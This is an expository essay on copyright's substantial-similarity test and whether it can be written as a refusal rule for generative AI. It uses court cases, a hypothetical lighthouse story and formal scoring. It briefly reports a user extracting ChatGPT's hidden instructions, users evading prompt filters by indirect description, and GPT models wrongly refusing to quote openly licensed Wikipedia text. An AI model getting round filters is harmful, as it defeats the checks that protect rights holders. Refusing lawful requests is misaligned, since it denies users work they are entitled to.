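# Copyright's Substantial-Similarity Test as a Refusal Rule for Generative AI

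## Copyright infringement and automated refusal: the basic terms

Copyright gives the author of a book, picture, song or computer program control over who may copy it. In the United States, the owner has the exclusive rights to reproduce the work, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and prepare adaptations of it. If those rights covered only exact copies, an imitator could avoid infringement by changing a few words. American courts therefore ask whether the later work is "substantially similar" to what the law protects in the earlier one. Judges and juries decide this case by case, with no fixed threshold for how much copying is too much.

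Generative AI systems, which write text or make images on request, have made copyright infringement an engineering problem as well as a legal one. They learn from enormous collections of human work and occasionally produce something very close to a work in the collection. Developers therefore build systems to decline some requests or withhold some outputs. Sometimes a court order requires such safeguards. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) mentions a lawsuit in which Concord Music Group and the AI company Anthropic agreed to an order requiring Anthropic to maintain safeguards against infringing outputs. Unlike a court, which can spend months on one pair of works, a program has to decide immediately on any request, using a test written in advance.

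### What a copyright owner has to prove

The basic test for infringement comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a Kansas telephone company, sued Feist, a publisher that had used its white pages without permission. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copyists. Feist had plainly copied, but Rural lost because an owner must prove both that it has a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work.

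"Original" here means only that the author created the material independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. Nearly everything people write meets this standard. Names, towns and telephone numbers are not original, because they are facts that existed before Rural printed them, and listing subscribers alphabetically adds no creative choice. Rural's directory as a whole did have a valid copyright, since it contained a foreword and some original material in the yellow pages, but Feist had taken none of that material.

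Courts divide the second element into copying in fact and the taking of protected expression. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered the two in order in *Woodland v. Hill* (2025). Rodney Woodland, a model and photographer, claimed that eight Instagram photographs posted by the musician Lil Nas X infringed twelve of his own. He first had to show that the musician had copied him, because independent creation is a complete defence, however close the match. The Supreme Court had made the same point in *Feist* with the example of two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. Both poems are original, and each poet can hold a copyright.

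Direct evidence of copying is rare, so plaintiffs usually prove copying by showing access and similarity. Access means a reasonable possibility that the defendant saw the earlier work. A plaintiff can show it by tracing a chain of events from the work to the defendant, or by showing that the work circulated widely. Woodland's posts had between eight and seventy-five likes each, and the court held that two people's use of a platform with over a billion users raised only a "bare possibility" of access. His claim failed on access, and the court found that it also failed at the next step.

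That step is to decide whether the defendant took enough protected expression to make the two works substantially similar. The term can be confusing because similarity is also used earlier, as evidence of copying. The Ninth Circuit separates the two uses in a footnote. Similarities that help to prove copying "need not be extensive", while substantial similarity is a stricter standard based only on what the copyright covers. In a photograph, that means the selection and arrangement of the elements, and Woodland's selection and arrangement differed from the musician's. Courts have several tests for this comparison, and part of the Ninth Circuit's test is for the jury alone to decide.

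Fair use, a separate defence, can excuse copying that would otherwise infringe. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market. A single case can involve both substantial similarity and fair use. The photographer Jeffrey Sedlik sued the tattoo artist Kat Von D, claiming that her tattoo of Miles Davis infringed his copyright in a photograph of the musician. In January 2026, as Sujek recounts in *Facts Not Feelings*, a panel of three appeals judges upheld a jury verdict for Von D. The jury had found that the tattoo and its sketches were not substantially similar to the photograph, and that her social media posts showing the photograph and the tattoo were fair use. In June, the Ninth Circuit vacated the panel's opinion, so it is no longer law, and sent the case to a larger panel of the court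 (*Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, 2026).

### How a generative model works, and where a refusal can act

A generative model is a mathematical function that turns an input, the prompt, into new text, images or other content. As the Copyright Office explains, the developer of a text model begins with a neural network, a function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. Software splits the training texts into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). The network predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. One pass over a line of *Pride and Prejudice* makes "people" a slightly more probable continuation of "There are few". To generate new text, the trained model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and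 the system picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Many image models instead learn to predict the random noise that developers have added to captioned pictures. Such a model can then create a new picture from a caption by starting with pure noise and gradually removing the noise it predicts.

Training of this kind mostly teaches a model general patterns, but it can also leave the model able to recite text from its training data. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives the opening line of *The Fellowship of the Ring* and continues with Tolkien's text word for word. Researchers disagree about how much of its training data a model memorises.

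Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, stress that a model by itself is inert, and that companies embed it in a larger software system before the public can use it. A developer can therefore build refusals into the model itself or into several parts of the surrounding system.

After initial training, a model goes through a stage called alignment, in which people rate prompts and outputs and the developer adjusts the model accordingly. Lee and colleagues list legal compliance among the possible aims of alignment. In a variant called Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own drafts according to written principles. *Position* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an internalised refusal, meaning that the model may decline to produce infringing content even though the underlying information remains in its weights.

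A filter can check the prompt before it reaches the model and block, for example, any mention of a famous cartoon character. Developers can also put restrictions in the system prompt, hidden text that accompanies every request. The Copyright Office cites a user who got ChatGPT to print what appeared to be its own instructions, including one against making images in the style of any artist whose latest work dated from after 1912. Checks at this stage take little compute, but they can't take the output into account. *AMCR* (2025), a paper on image generators, notes that users get around prompt filters by describing what they want indirectly.

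**The generation process.** A constraint can also act while a model is generating text or an image. A method by He and colleagues runs two models side by side, a strong one trained on text of mixed legal status and a weaker one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token it blends their predictions, following the strong model as closely as it can while staying within a set distance of the weaker one. This distance is treated as a budget, and any unused part carries over to later steps. If the prompt looks like the opening of a memorised book, generation starts with a smaller budget. The method makes verbatim continuation less likely without refusing the prompt. For images, *AMCR* proposes detecting partial infringement while the model is turning noise into a picture, and adjusting the process at that point.

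GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests computer code, has a check on its finished output. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option, introduced that June, to block any suggestion of 150 characters or more that matches public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. According to GitHub's documentation, *Code referencing*, less than one percent of suggestions match.

All four concern what a model produces. Whether the developer could lawfully copy the training data is a separate question, and Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that no later filter can cure unlawful copying during training. Other scholars dispute their premise that unlicensed training infringes, defending it as fair use. Even if training is fair use, a developer could still face a claim over a particular output.

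### The refusal target as a function

It helps to write the test down. Let *x* be the prompt, *y* the output, and *R* a set of reference works, meaning the protected works with which the output is compared. A refusal target consists of a scoring function *s* and a threshold *τ*. The function takes the prompt, the output and the reference works and returns a number, and the threshold turns that number into a decision:

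refuse if *s*(*x*, *y*, *R*) ≥ *τ*, and allow if *s*(*x*, *y*, *R*) < *τ*.

In Copilot's filter, *y* is the suggested code together with some of the code around it, *R* is an index of all public repositories on GitHub, *s* is roughly the length of the longest match, and *τ* is 150 characters. Code from private repositories or from outside GitHub is missing from *R*, so Copilot could reproduce pages of it and the score would stay at zero. The score also ignores licences, so it treats freely reusable code the same as code that nobody may reuse. Customers can now choose to allow matching suggestions, a change GitHub made later, and GitHub then notifies them of the repositories where the code appears and the licences it has detected.

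The other places need a reduced version of the function. A prompt filter has no *y*, so it scores only the request. A constraint during generation works on an unfinished *y* and spreads the threshold over many small steps. In training, the score is used as a grade and is no longer computed once training ends. The trained model's behavior approximates the target, closely on requests like those in its training and less predictably on others.

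### Rules, standards, proxies and errors

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes what it forbids in advance, while a standard leaves part of that to whoever decides the case. A library that charges a fine after twenty-one days applies a rule, and any borrower can work out whether a fine is due. If it also charges for damage "beyond ordinary wear", it applies a standard, and a librarian has to decide whether a coffee stain counts. Substantial similarity is a standard, while Copilot's 150-character threshold is a rule, as was the 1912 cut-off.

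To turn a standard into a rule, engineers look for a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of the question they care about. For example, a teacher might count the sentences an essay shares with an encyclopedia to judge whether the pupil wrote it. A study by He and colleagues openly uses a proxy for infringement. They call the determination of infringement "inherently contextual", so they measure copying from sixteen copyrighted novels with six scores for shared words and passages. Two of these scores count only above a threshold of 0.4, which comes from earlier research and has no counterpart in copyright law.

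Some proxies avoid the similarity question altogether. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, respect copyright when they choose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. The agents chose from 200 images, half of them public-domain images from the US National Park Service and half from a commercial stock library. The researchers matched the two halves for subject and quality, so an agent could tell them apart only by reading a copyright notice in the file's metadata. Each image therefore had a label, the answer counted as correct, before testing began. The labels are clear because the agent uses the whole picture, so there is no dispute about how much it took, and because the researchers excluded situations where fair use was plausible. They also excluded images that a model generates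 itself, for which substantial similarity becomes hard to judge.

A refusal target can produce two kinds of error. A false refusal declines an output that the law would have allowed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports some from OpenAI's GPT models, which occasionally declined to repeat passages from Wikipedia and cited copyright policy, although Wikipedia licenses its text for anyone to reuse. A missed infringement is an output that the system allows although a court would find it infringing. Suppose a parent asks for a birthday card with a cartoon beagle, and the system draws an unmistakable Snoopy in a pose that no published strip contains. A filter that looks for copies of existing drawings would miss it. The Copyright Office discusses this difficulty, drawing on the legal scholar Matthew Sag, who named it the Snoopy problem: the more abstractly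 the law protects a work, the more likely a model is to copy it.

For a given score, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If GitHub lowered its threshold from 150 characters to 30, the filter would catch more short borrowings but also block more of the stock phrases that every programmer types. Reducing both errors at once requires a better score.

### The question

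Let *V* be the verdict a court would reach on an output, either "infringing" or "not infringing". Can a developer choose *s*, *R* and *τ* in advance so that the system refuses the outputs for which *V* is "infringing" and allows the rest?

Part of the difficulty is that *V* depends on facts that appear in neither text. The two poets' poems match perfectly, but neither infringes because neither poet copied. Feist's listings also matched perfectly and did not infringe, because copyright did not protect the material. A score based only on resemblance gets both cases wrong at any threshold that would catch an ordinary verbatim copy. The developer also has few verdicts to learn from, since hardly any outputs reach a court, and those verdicts can change. For example, anyone who added the *Sedlik* panel opinion to a training set in January 2026 had to remove it in June.

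Exact agreement with courts may therefore be unrealistic. A developer could settle for a target that agrees with them most of the time, provided that someone has measured how often it allows infringing output and how often it refuses lawful output.

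## Substantial similarity as courts decide it

Congress has never defined substantial similarity, and the Supreme Court has not specified a test for it. The regional federal appeals courts have developed their own tests, and the same claim can succeed under one and fail under another.

The first is a picture book called *The Cold Lighthouse*. An old keeper runs out of lamp oil during a storm while the fishing fleet is still at sea. He keeps a fire going by burning his furniture one piece at a time, remembering who gave him each piece before he burns it. In the morning the fishermen find him sitting on the floor of an empty room, and each brings him a chair from home, none of them matching. The pictures are grey watercolours, and the text is sparse and sad.

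The second is an animated film, *Hot Seat*, about a wisecracking robot that runs a beacon on a space station. The power fails while a convoy is approaching, so the robot feeds its furniture to the reactor, joking about whoever gave it each piece. The pilots land safely, and each of them tears a seat out of a ship for the robot, though none of the seats match. The film is loud, neon-coloured and full of songs, and it contains no sentence or picture from the book. But the director admits that she took the story from the book, so copying in fact is undisputed, and the only open question is whether she took too much protected expression.

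### The ordinary observer and "total concept and feel"

The oldest approach leaves the comparison to an ordinary member of the public. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version in *Peter Pan Fabrics v. Martin Weiner* (1960), a dispute over dress fabrics. Under his test, a design infringes if an ordinary observer who was not looking for differences would overlook them and find the same aesthetic appeal in both designs.

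The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, still uses a form of this test. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a request for Supreme Court review by Kozinski, Toberoff and colleagues, describes it as a single step in which the court compares the works as wholes and asks whether an ordinary observer would see their protectable elements "as coming from one creative source". According to the petition, the Third, Fifth, Seventh and D.C. Circuits do much the same.

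*Hot Seat* would probably pass this comparison. Most viewers would notice the robot, the songs and the colours, none of which come from the book. A parent who had read *The Cold Lighthouse* aloud many times might recognise the story from the burning chairs, so much depends on which observer the court uses. The Second Circuit calls for a "more discerning" observer when a work mixes protected and unprotected material. That observer would disregard the storm and the failing light, and pay more attention to the keeper burning his furniture.

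The phrase "total concept and feel" comes from *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card Co.* (1970), a Ninth Circuit case. United's cards resembled Roth's in their characters, phrases, lettering and layout. The trial judge found no infringement because most of these elements were unprotected individually. The appeals court agreed about the separate elements but said the judge should have considered together the text, the artwork and the connection between them. It found that Roth's combination was original and that United's cards had the same total concept and feel.

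Judge Anthony Johnstone, in his Ninth Circuit concurrence in the Sedlik tattoo case, reads *Roth* as a decision about selection and arrangement, in which "total concept and feel" was a label for an original combination of ordinary parts. The author of *The Cold Lighthouse* could use that argument. Burning furniture for warmth and a gift from grateful neighbours are both old devices, but her combination of them is her own. If a court takes "feel" literally, she has almost no case, because a mournful watercolour and a neon musical feel different.

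### The extrinsic and intrinsic tests

The Ninth Circuit turned *Roth*'s phrase into half of a two-part test in *Sid & Marty Krofft Television Productions v. McDonald's* (1977). The Kroffts claimed that McDonald's had copied their children's television show, *H.R. Pufnstuf*, for an advertising campaign featuring a character called Mayor McCheese.

The court divided the comparison into an extrinsic and an intrinsic part. In the extrinsic part, a judge or jury decided whether the two works shared an idea, using criteria that could be listed, such as the type of artwork, the subject matter and the setting. In the intrinsic part, the jury decided whether an ordinary reasonable person would find that the works also expressed that idea in similar ways. Experts could help only with the extrinsic part. McDonald's pointed to differences in the characters' clothing, colours and mannerisms, but the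 court upheld the verdict against it because the campaign had captured the show's total concept and feel.

Over the next decade, judges added theme and mood to the list of things to compare under the extrinsic test, until the list covered nearly every identifiable feature of a work. In *Shaw v. Lindheim* (1990), the Ninth Circuit acknowledged the change and redefined both tests. The extrinsic test became an objective comparison of expression, which left the intrinsic test as a subjective judgment "virtually devoid of analysis".

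A Ninth Circuit case about two stories now runs as follows:

1. The judge filters out what copyright does not protect, including facts and ideas.
2. The judge compares what is left under eight headings: plot, themes, dialogue, mood, setting, pace, characters and sequence of events. The owner can also argue that the works share an original selection and arrangement.
3. If no reasonable jury could find enough similarity here, the defendant wins without a trial.
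4. Otherwise the case goes to a jury, which also applies the intrinsic test. The owner has to satisfy both tests.

*The Cold Lighthouse* would have a fair chance of getting past the judge. The setting, mood and dialogue differ, but the sequence of events matches in detail, down to the mismatched chairs. The jurors would then compare the total concept and feel of the two works. If they decided that a sad book and a noisy film felt different, the author would lose even if the plots matched closely.

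### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

The Second Circuit used a different approach in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) because an ordinary observer is little help in comparing software that most people can't read. A programmer at Altai had copied part of a Computer Associates program. When Altai found out, it had other programmers rewrite the copied part without seeing the original code. The court had to decide whether the rewritten program still contained too much of the original's structure.

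The court in *Computer Associates v. Altai* used a three-step test, which researchers have since tried to imitate in software. The first step, abstraction, breaks the original program into levels, from individual lines of code up to the program's general purpose. The court then filters each level, removing ideas, public-domain material and anything dictated by efficiency or outside constraints, such as the need to work with a particular computer. Finally, it compares the remaining protected material with the accused program and considers how important the copied part is to the whole original. So little protected material remained in the Computer Associates program that Altai's rewritten version did not infringe.

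The court designed these steps for software, but they also work on a story. At its most abstract, *The Cold Lighthouse* is about someone who gives up his possessions to save strangers, which is an idea, so a court would filter it out. It would probably also filter out the storm and the failing light as stock elements. The book's exact words and drawings are protected, but the film uses none of them. The sequence of events falls between these levels: each piece of furniture brings back its giver, and the people he saved replace what he burned. If this sequence survives filtration, the author has a strong case, because the film took nearly all of it and it is the heart of the book.

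Judges could disagree about that "if." A judge who considered the sequence too general would filter it out as an idea, and the film would be lawful. But the author would at least lose for a reason she could challenge on appeal. The film's cheerful mood, which might decide the case before a California jury, would matter much less.

### The Miles Davis tattoo

*Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* raised this problem with real works. In 1989 Jeffrey Sedlik photographed Miles Davis making a "Shh!" gesture against a black background. Sedlik arranged Davis's fingers to suggest a series of musical notes, adjusted his hair, and chose his clothes and the lighting.

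In 2017 Kat Von D offered her friend Blake Farmer, who played the trumpet, a free tattoo of Davis. Farmer chose Sedlik's photograph partly because most other pictures showed Davis playing, which he thought would not suit an arm. Von D traced the photograph, made a stencil, and did nearly all of the shading freehand with the photograph hanging beside her. Her shop promoted the tattoo online as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

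At the trial in January 2024, jurors could examine the tattoo on Farmer's arm. Von D conceded that four of her posts were substantially similar to the photograph because the photograph was visible in them, and the jury found that those posts were fair use. The jury also found that the tattoo, a sketch and four other posts were not substantially similar to the photograph. Von D had testified that she added shading and texture to the face and changed the hair to give a sense of movement. She had also left out the black background, Davis's clothing and Sedlik's reflection in his eyes.

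Jurors do not have to explain their verdict. The trial judge inferred that they thought Von D had copied only unprotected elements, which could include Davis's own features. They may just as well have felt that a tattoo gave a different impression from a studio photograph. The jury instructions allowed either explanation because they described the intrinsic test as a "holistic comparison" of total concept and feel.

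On January 2, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict. It would not second-guess the jury on the intrinsic test, and since Sedlik had to satisfy both tests, it did not consider the extrinsic one. Sedlik had argued that the similarities were so overwhelming that the intrinsic test was unnecessary. The court had accepted such an argument once, in a 2017 case between the fabric designer Unicolors and the retailer Urban Outfitters. But a judge had decided that case before trial, and the panel was unwilling to use it to overturn a jury's verdict.

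Two of the three judges, Kim Wardlaw and Johnstone, agreed that precedent required this result but wrote separately to say the precedent was wrong. Wardlaw argued that the intrinsic test conflicts with the Copyright Act because it asks jurors to compare the works' total concept and feel, while the Act denies protection to any "concept". A work's feel may also come from parts that nobody owns. She added that comparing works in different media is especially hard for untrained observers, who may miss similarities an expert could point out.

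Johnstone's main complaint was that the test favours defendants. A defendant can win before trial by defeating the extrinsic test, but an owner almost always has to go to trial, because only a jury can apply the intrinsic test. If the jury wrongly finds infringement, judges can filter out the unprotected elements and set the verdict aside. In *Gray v. Hudson* (2022), the Ninth Circuit affirmed a trial judge's decision to throw out a jury's infringement verdict. Owners have no comparable remedy when a jury wrongly finds no infringement. According to Johnstone, the Ninth Circuit has never reversed a no-infringement verdict under the intrinsic test.

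This procedural argument is stronger than the judges' use of the tattoo to show that the test gives wrong answers. Both judges thought the tattoo clearly infringed, but the jurors, who could look at it in person, disagreed. Someone who thinks ordinary people should decide how much borrowing is too much might conclude that the system worked properly. The procedural argument would still hold, because a losing owner should be able to find out whether the jury followed the law, and Sedlik had no way to do that under the intrinsic test.

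*Ninth Circuit Accepts En Banc Review in Sedlik Copyright Case*, by Sedlik's law firm, Glaser Weil, reports that Sedlik petitioned for a rehearing in February and urged the court to replace the intrinsic test with a more objective comparison of elements. On June 9, a majority of the court's non-recused active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel (en banc), and the order vacated the January opinion. At the September 29 argument, Sedlik's lawyer asked the judges to stop using the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*.

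The case was still undecided on November 1, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026). The en banc court has taken over the entire case, so it could abolish the intrinsic test, rewrite it, or decide the appeal on another ground. Until it rules, the older precedents bind trial judges in the circuit.

### *Top Gun* and the work of filtering

On the same day as the *Sedlik* panel opinion, another panel of the same court decided *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corp.* (2026), a case that never reached a jury. In 1983, Ehud Yonay wrote "Top Guns", a magazine article about the US Navy's school for fighter pilots. Paramount bought the rights and made *Top Gun*. Yonay's widow and son used a right that American law gives authors' heirs to end that agreement in 2020, and sued when Paramount released a sequel, *Top Gun: Maverick*, in 2022. Judge Miller upheld judgment for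 Paramount on the extrinsic test alone.

Miller's treatment of a fighter plane shows how filtering works. The heirs pointed out that both works feature the F-14's movable wings, which help the film's heroes escape from an enemy airfield. Miller reasoned that anyone may write about the wings because the F-14 really has them. Yonay's comparison of the open wings to an eagle's is protected, but it does not appear in the film. The only dialogue the works share is "fight's on", which real pilots say before training exercises. Miller reached the same result on the other comparisons and concluded that the works were similar only in unprotected elements.

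The heirs also claimed that the film had copied the article's selection and arrangement. Miller's answer shows why a court can't delete every unprotected element and compare the rest. A plot consists of events, none of which is protected on its own, so deleting them all would leave no plot to compare. The court has to consider the events together and look for a shared pattern that is both "particular" and "coherent". The heirs offered patterns such as beautiful flying scenes interrupted by violent manoeuvres, which Miller found too abstract. A claim based on *The Cold Lighthouse* would be stronger here, because its author could point to a specific chain of events that the film repeats in order.

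The amount of similarity required can also vary with the work. Miller gave the article full protection, so the heirs had to show substantial similarity. The Ninth Circuit requires a later picture to be "virtually identical" to infringe a picture of a red bouncy ball on a blank canvas, because artists can paint that subject in only a few ways.

Much of the dispute was about experts. The heirs' expert, a screenwriter and film professor named Henry Bean, found the works substantially similar. The trial judge excluded his report because he had not filtered out unprotected material, such as a brass bell in a bar near the real school and the fact that the training is hard. Paramount's expert, Andrew Craig, a former instructor at the school, testified that the article was accurate. The judge allowed this testimony because it helped to identify the facts that Paramount was free to use. Comparing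 the article with the film could not have identified them, since that required knowledge of the Navy.

The heirs, who lost at the stage of the Ninth Circuit's test where judges dissect the work, then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, in the petition by Kozinski and colleagues. They object to this stage, which Sedlik's lawyers want to keep. They argue that judges who dissect a work lose sight of the whole and take away a decision that belongs to a jury. Sedlik, also a copyright owner, lost at the jury stage and complains that the jurors had too little guidance.

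The heirs argue in their petition that the appeals courts are deeply divided and that the Fourth and Eighth Circuits largely follow the Ninth. The division is real, though the heirs' lawyers have an interest in making it look sharp. They count the Second Circuit among the courts that reject dissection, but that court wrote *Altai*, and even its ordinary observer is supposed to look for similarity in protected elements. The heirs might well have lost in New York too, since the film contains none of the article's distinctive prose. Paramount initially declined to respond to the petition, but in August its lawyer, Metlitsky, wrote that the Supreme Court had called for a response (*Yonay et al. v. Paramount Pictures Corp.*, 2026).

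### The European test

The European Union's Court of Justice chose a different test in *Mio and konektra*, decided in December 2025. The ruling covered two furniture disputes, one over dining tables sold by the Swedish retailer Mio and the other over furniture compatible with the USM Haller modular system, sold by the German company konektra. Swedish and German courts had asked how to decide whether copyright protects such objects and when a competitor infringes it.

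The Court of Justice held that a national court deciding infringement must determine whether the later product recognisably reproduces creative elements of the protected work, meaning elements that reflect the author's free choices and personality. The Court rejected a test based on whether two objects make the same overall visual impression. It also held that a highly original work does not get broader protection than a less original one.

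*The Cold Lighthouse* would have a better chance under this test than before a jury in California. Its author would have to show that the furniture sequence reflects her own creative choices and that a viewer can recognise it in the film. Changing watercolour to neon would not save *Hot Seat* if the sequence were still recognisable. Von D would have had trouble relying on the different feel of a tattoo if a court could recognise Sedlik's lighting and arrangement of the fingers in the tattoo. Courts can still disagree about what is recognisable and to whom.

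### What a verdict depends on besides the two works

Jurors also learn facts at trial that should not affect how similar two works look to them. *Judging Similarity* (2014), by the legal scholars Shyamkrishna Balganesh, Irina Manta and Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, tested whether such facts influence people anyway. Lay participants compared works, and some first learned that the second work was a copy or that the creator of the first had put a lot of labour into it. These participants were more inclined to see the works as similar.

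This complicates the usual order of proof. The director's admission that she copied *The Cold Lighthouse* should settle only whether copying occurred, but it could also make the film look more like the book to jurors. Such evidence does not always win the case for the owner. The *Sedlik* jury found for Von D even though nobody disputed that she had worked from the photograph.

Who makes the comparison also matters. Wardlaw quoted an Eleventh Circuit opinion about architectural plans, which warned that jurors may make a mistake even with proper instructions. In the opinion's rough illustration, jurors who see that 90 percent of one work is a copy of another will find it hard to accept that there is no infringement, even when the only protected part is the 15 percent or so that the defendant did not copy. A judge who first filters out the unprotected parts would see little similarity in what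 remains. In *Sedlik*, by contrast, the jury saw too little similarity, while two judges saw a great deal.

For a protected work *w* and an output *y*, the verdict *V* from the previous section becomes

*V* = *V*(*w*, *y*; *j*, *d*, *e*, *t*),

where *j* is the jurisdiction, *d* is whoever decides, *e* is the evidence and *t* is the date. A similarity score calculated from *w* and *y* alone leaves out the last four. It has to give *Hot Seat* the same number in New York, California and Sweden, before a judge or a jury, and whether or not the director admits to copying.

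The strength of a claim can also depend on the date. If the en banc court abolishes the intrinsic test, the infringement claim over *The Cold Lighthouse* could immediately become much stronger in California, even though the book and the film would be the same.

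## Ideas and expression

The copyright claim over *The Cold Lighthouse* depends on whether the book's chain of events counts as an idea or as expression. The distinction comes from section 102(b) of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. §102(b)), under which copyright never extends to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form the author gives it. Anyone may take those things from a book without permission, because the author owns only her way of expressing them.

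The rule that copyright protects expression but not ideas is older than the statute that codifies it. In *Baker v. Selden* (1880), Selden's book explained a new method of bookkeeping and included blank ledger forms. Baker had published a similar method with the columns arranged differently. The Supreme Court held that copyright covered Selden's explanation but not the method itself, for which he would have needed a patent. People who used the method could also draw the lines and headings it required.

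A bookkeeping method is fairly easy to separate from the prose that explains it. A plot is harder to separate from the writing, because it is both an idea and part of how the author tells the story.

### Hand's series of abstractions

Hand (1930) faced this problem in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures Corporation et al*, thirty years before his opinion on dress fabrics. Anne Nichols had written a hit play, *Abie's Irish Rose*, in which a young Jewish man secretly marries an Irish Catholic woman. Their fathers are furious, but the birth of twins eventually reconciles them. Universal's film *The Cohens and the Kellys* also had a Jewish father, an Irish father, a secret marriage and a reconciliation. But its families were neighbours who already hated each other, and its plot centred on a fortune that the Jewish father thought he had inherited but that belonged to the Irish father.

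Hand pointed out that descriptions of a play become more general as they leave out more of what happens. The most general might be a single statement of what the play is about, or only its title. Protection has to stop somewhere in this "series of abstractions," or a playwright could keep others from using her ideas. Hand did not try to define where, writing, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

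He still ruled for Universal, because the quarrel, the marriage and the reconciliation were too general to protect and the comic fathers were stock figures.

Marquette University Law School's *Learned Hand* (2018) attributes part of Hand's lasting popularity to the appeal of aphorisms like this one in a sceptical age. Hand still decided cases despite his doubt. Balganesh (2024), in *Learned Hand's Copyright Law*, calls this method "empowered incertitude" and argues that it helps to explain why his copyright opinions have lasted. A judge can work this way because he only has to decide which side of the boundary one pair of works falls on. A developer who writes a refusal target has to set the boundary in advance, for every work in *R* and every output the model might produce.

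### Merger

Some ideas can be expressed in so few ways that protecting the words would amount to protecting the idea. Lawyers say that such an idea has merged with its expression, and anyone may copy the expression.

In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), Morrissey had written rules for a sweepstakes, and Procter & Gamble later used very similar wording for its own. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, ruled for Procter & Gamble. It accepted that Morrissey's wording was original and that other wordings were possible. But the subject was so narrow that only a few wordings were available, and someone who copyrighted a handful could have controlled the contest itself.

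The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to jewellery in *Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry Corp. v. Kalpakian* (1971). Rosenthal sold a bee-shaped pin set with nineteen white jewels and sued a competitor that also made jewelled bees. Rosenthal could not explain which arrangement of jewels would have been different enough to be lawful. The court concluded that the arrangement followed from the size and shape of the bee and the size of the jewels.

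Merger is difficult for an automated filter to apply because it depends on how many other ways an idea could be expressed, including ways nobody has used. A contest rule nearly identical to an earlier one might be lawful if there are only five sensible ways to write such a rule, but infringing if there are five thousand. The filter would have to estimate that number, which it can't do just by comparing the two rules.

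### One story at five levels

*The Cold Lighthouse* and *Hot Seat* can show what Hand's series does to a similarity score. Suppose an engineer describes the book at five levels of detail, breaks each description into separate statements, and counts how many are also true of the film. The score at level *k* is

*s*ₖ = *m*ₖ / *n*ₖ,

where *n*ₖ is the number of statements about the book and *m*ₖ is the number that the film shares. For the fourth level, suppose that the keeper burns ten pieces of furniture, and that the film repeats only one of them, a stool from a brother.

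| Level | Description of the book | Shared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | Someone gives up his possessions to save strangers, and they repay him. | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Outline | During a storm, a light fails while a fleet is out. Its keeper burns his furniture to keep it going, and the crews replace it. | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Scenes | An old man by the sea runs out of oil. He burns one piece at a time, sadly, recalling who gave it to him. The crews find him on the floor. Each brings a seat, from home, and none match. | 4 of 10 | 0.40 |
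| Details | What each of the ten pieces is, and who gave it. | 2 of 20 | 0.10 |
| Sentences | The sixty sentences of the text. | 0 of 60 | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system would refuse to produce *Hot Seat* if it compared themes or outlines, and allow it if it compared anything more detailed. None of these scores is wrong, because each measures the similarity of the same two works at a different level of detail.

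The engineer might try to avoid the choice by averaging the five scores. The average is 0.46, so the system would allow the film. But if she added a slightly reworded outline that also scored 0.80, the average would rise to 0.52 and the system would refuse it. If the system used the highest score instead, it would block every story about a sacrifice that strangers repay, and if it used only the score for sentences, it would allow an unauthorised French translation of the whole book.

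The comparison also depends on the wording chosen within a level. "The keeper of a light" describes both the old man and the robot, while "an old lighthouse keeper" describes only the man. Nothing in the book or the film determines which description the engineer should use. She could look to decided cases for guidance on how general to be, but that guidance comes from outside the two works.

### Measuring how much the original helps

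In *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022) propose a measure that compares how hard it is to make the later work with and without access to the original, regardless of surface resemblance. The more the original helps, the more of its expression the later work presumably contains.

Difficulty is measured here by the length of a computer program that prints the text. A program that prints the letter A three thousand times can be very short, but one that prints a page of original prose has to contain most of the information on that page. If the program receives a copy of the page as input, it can also be short, because it only has to print that input.

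For the formal version, treat every work as a string of bits. Let *M* be a program, *b* the material it may read for free, and *t* the number of steps it runs. The cost of using *M* to produce a string *z* is

*C*(*M*, *z* | *b*) = min { |*M*| + ⌈log *t*⌉ : *M* outputs *z* from *b* within *t* steps },

where |*M*| is the program's length in bits. The logarithm is a small charge for running time. A million steps add only about twenty bits, but the charge removes the advantage of a short program that tries every possible text until it reaches the right one.

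A court might accept a result that is close to the accused work *y* without being identical. Scheffler and colleagues therefore define *C̃*(*M*, *y* | *b*) as the lowest cost at which *M* produces any string "comparable" to *y*, although in their own examples comparable means identical. The complexity of *y* is then the cost of the best possible program:

*LK*(*y* | *b*) = min over all *M* of *C̃*(*M*, *y* | *b*).

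The letters stand for Leonid Levin and Andrey Kolmogorov, whose work on complexity the definition adapts.

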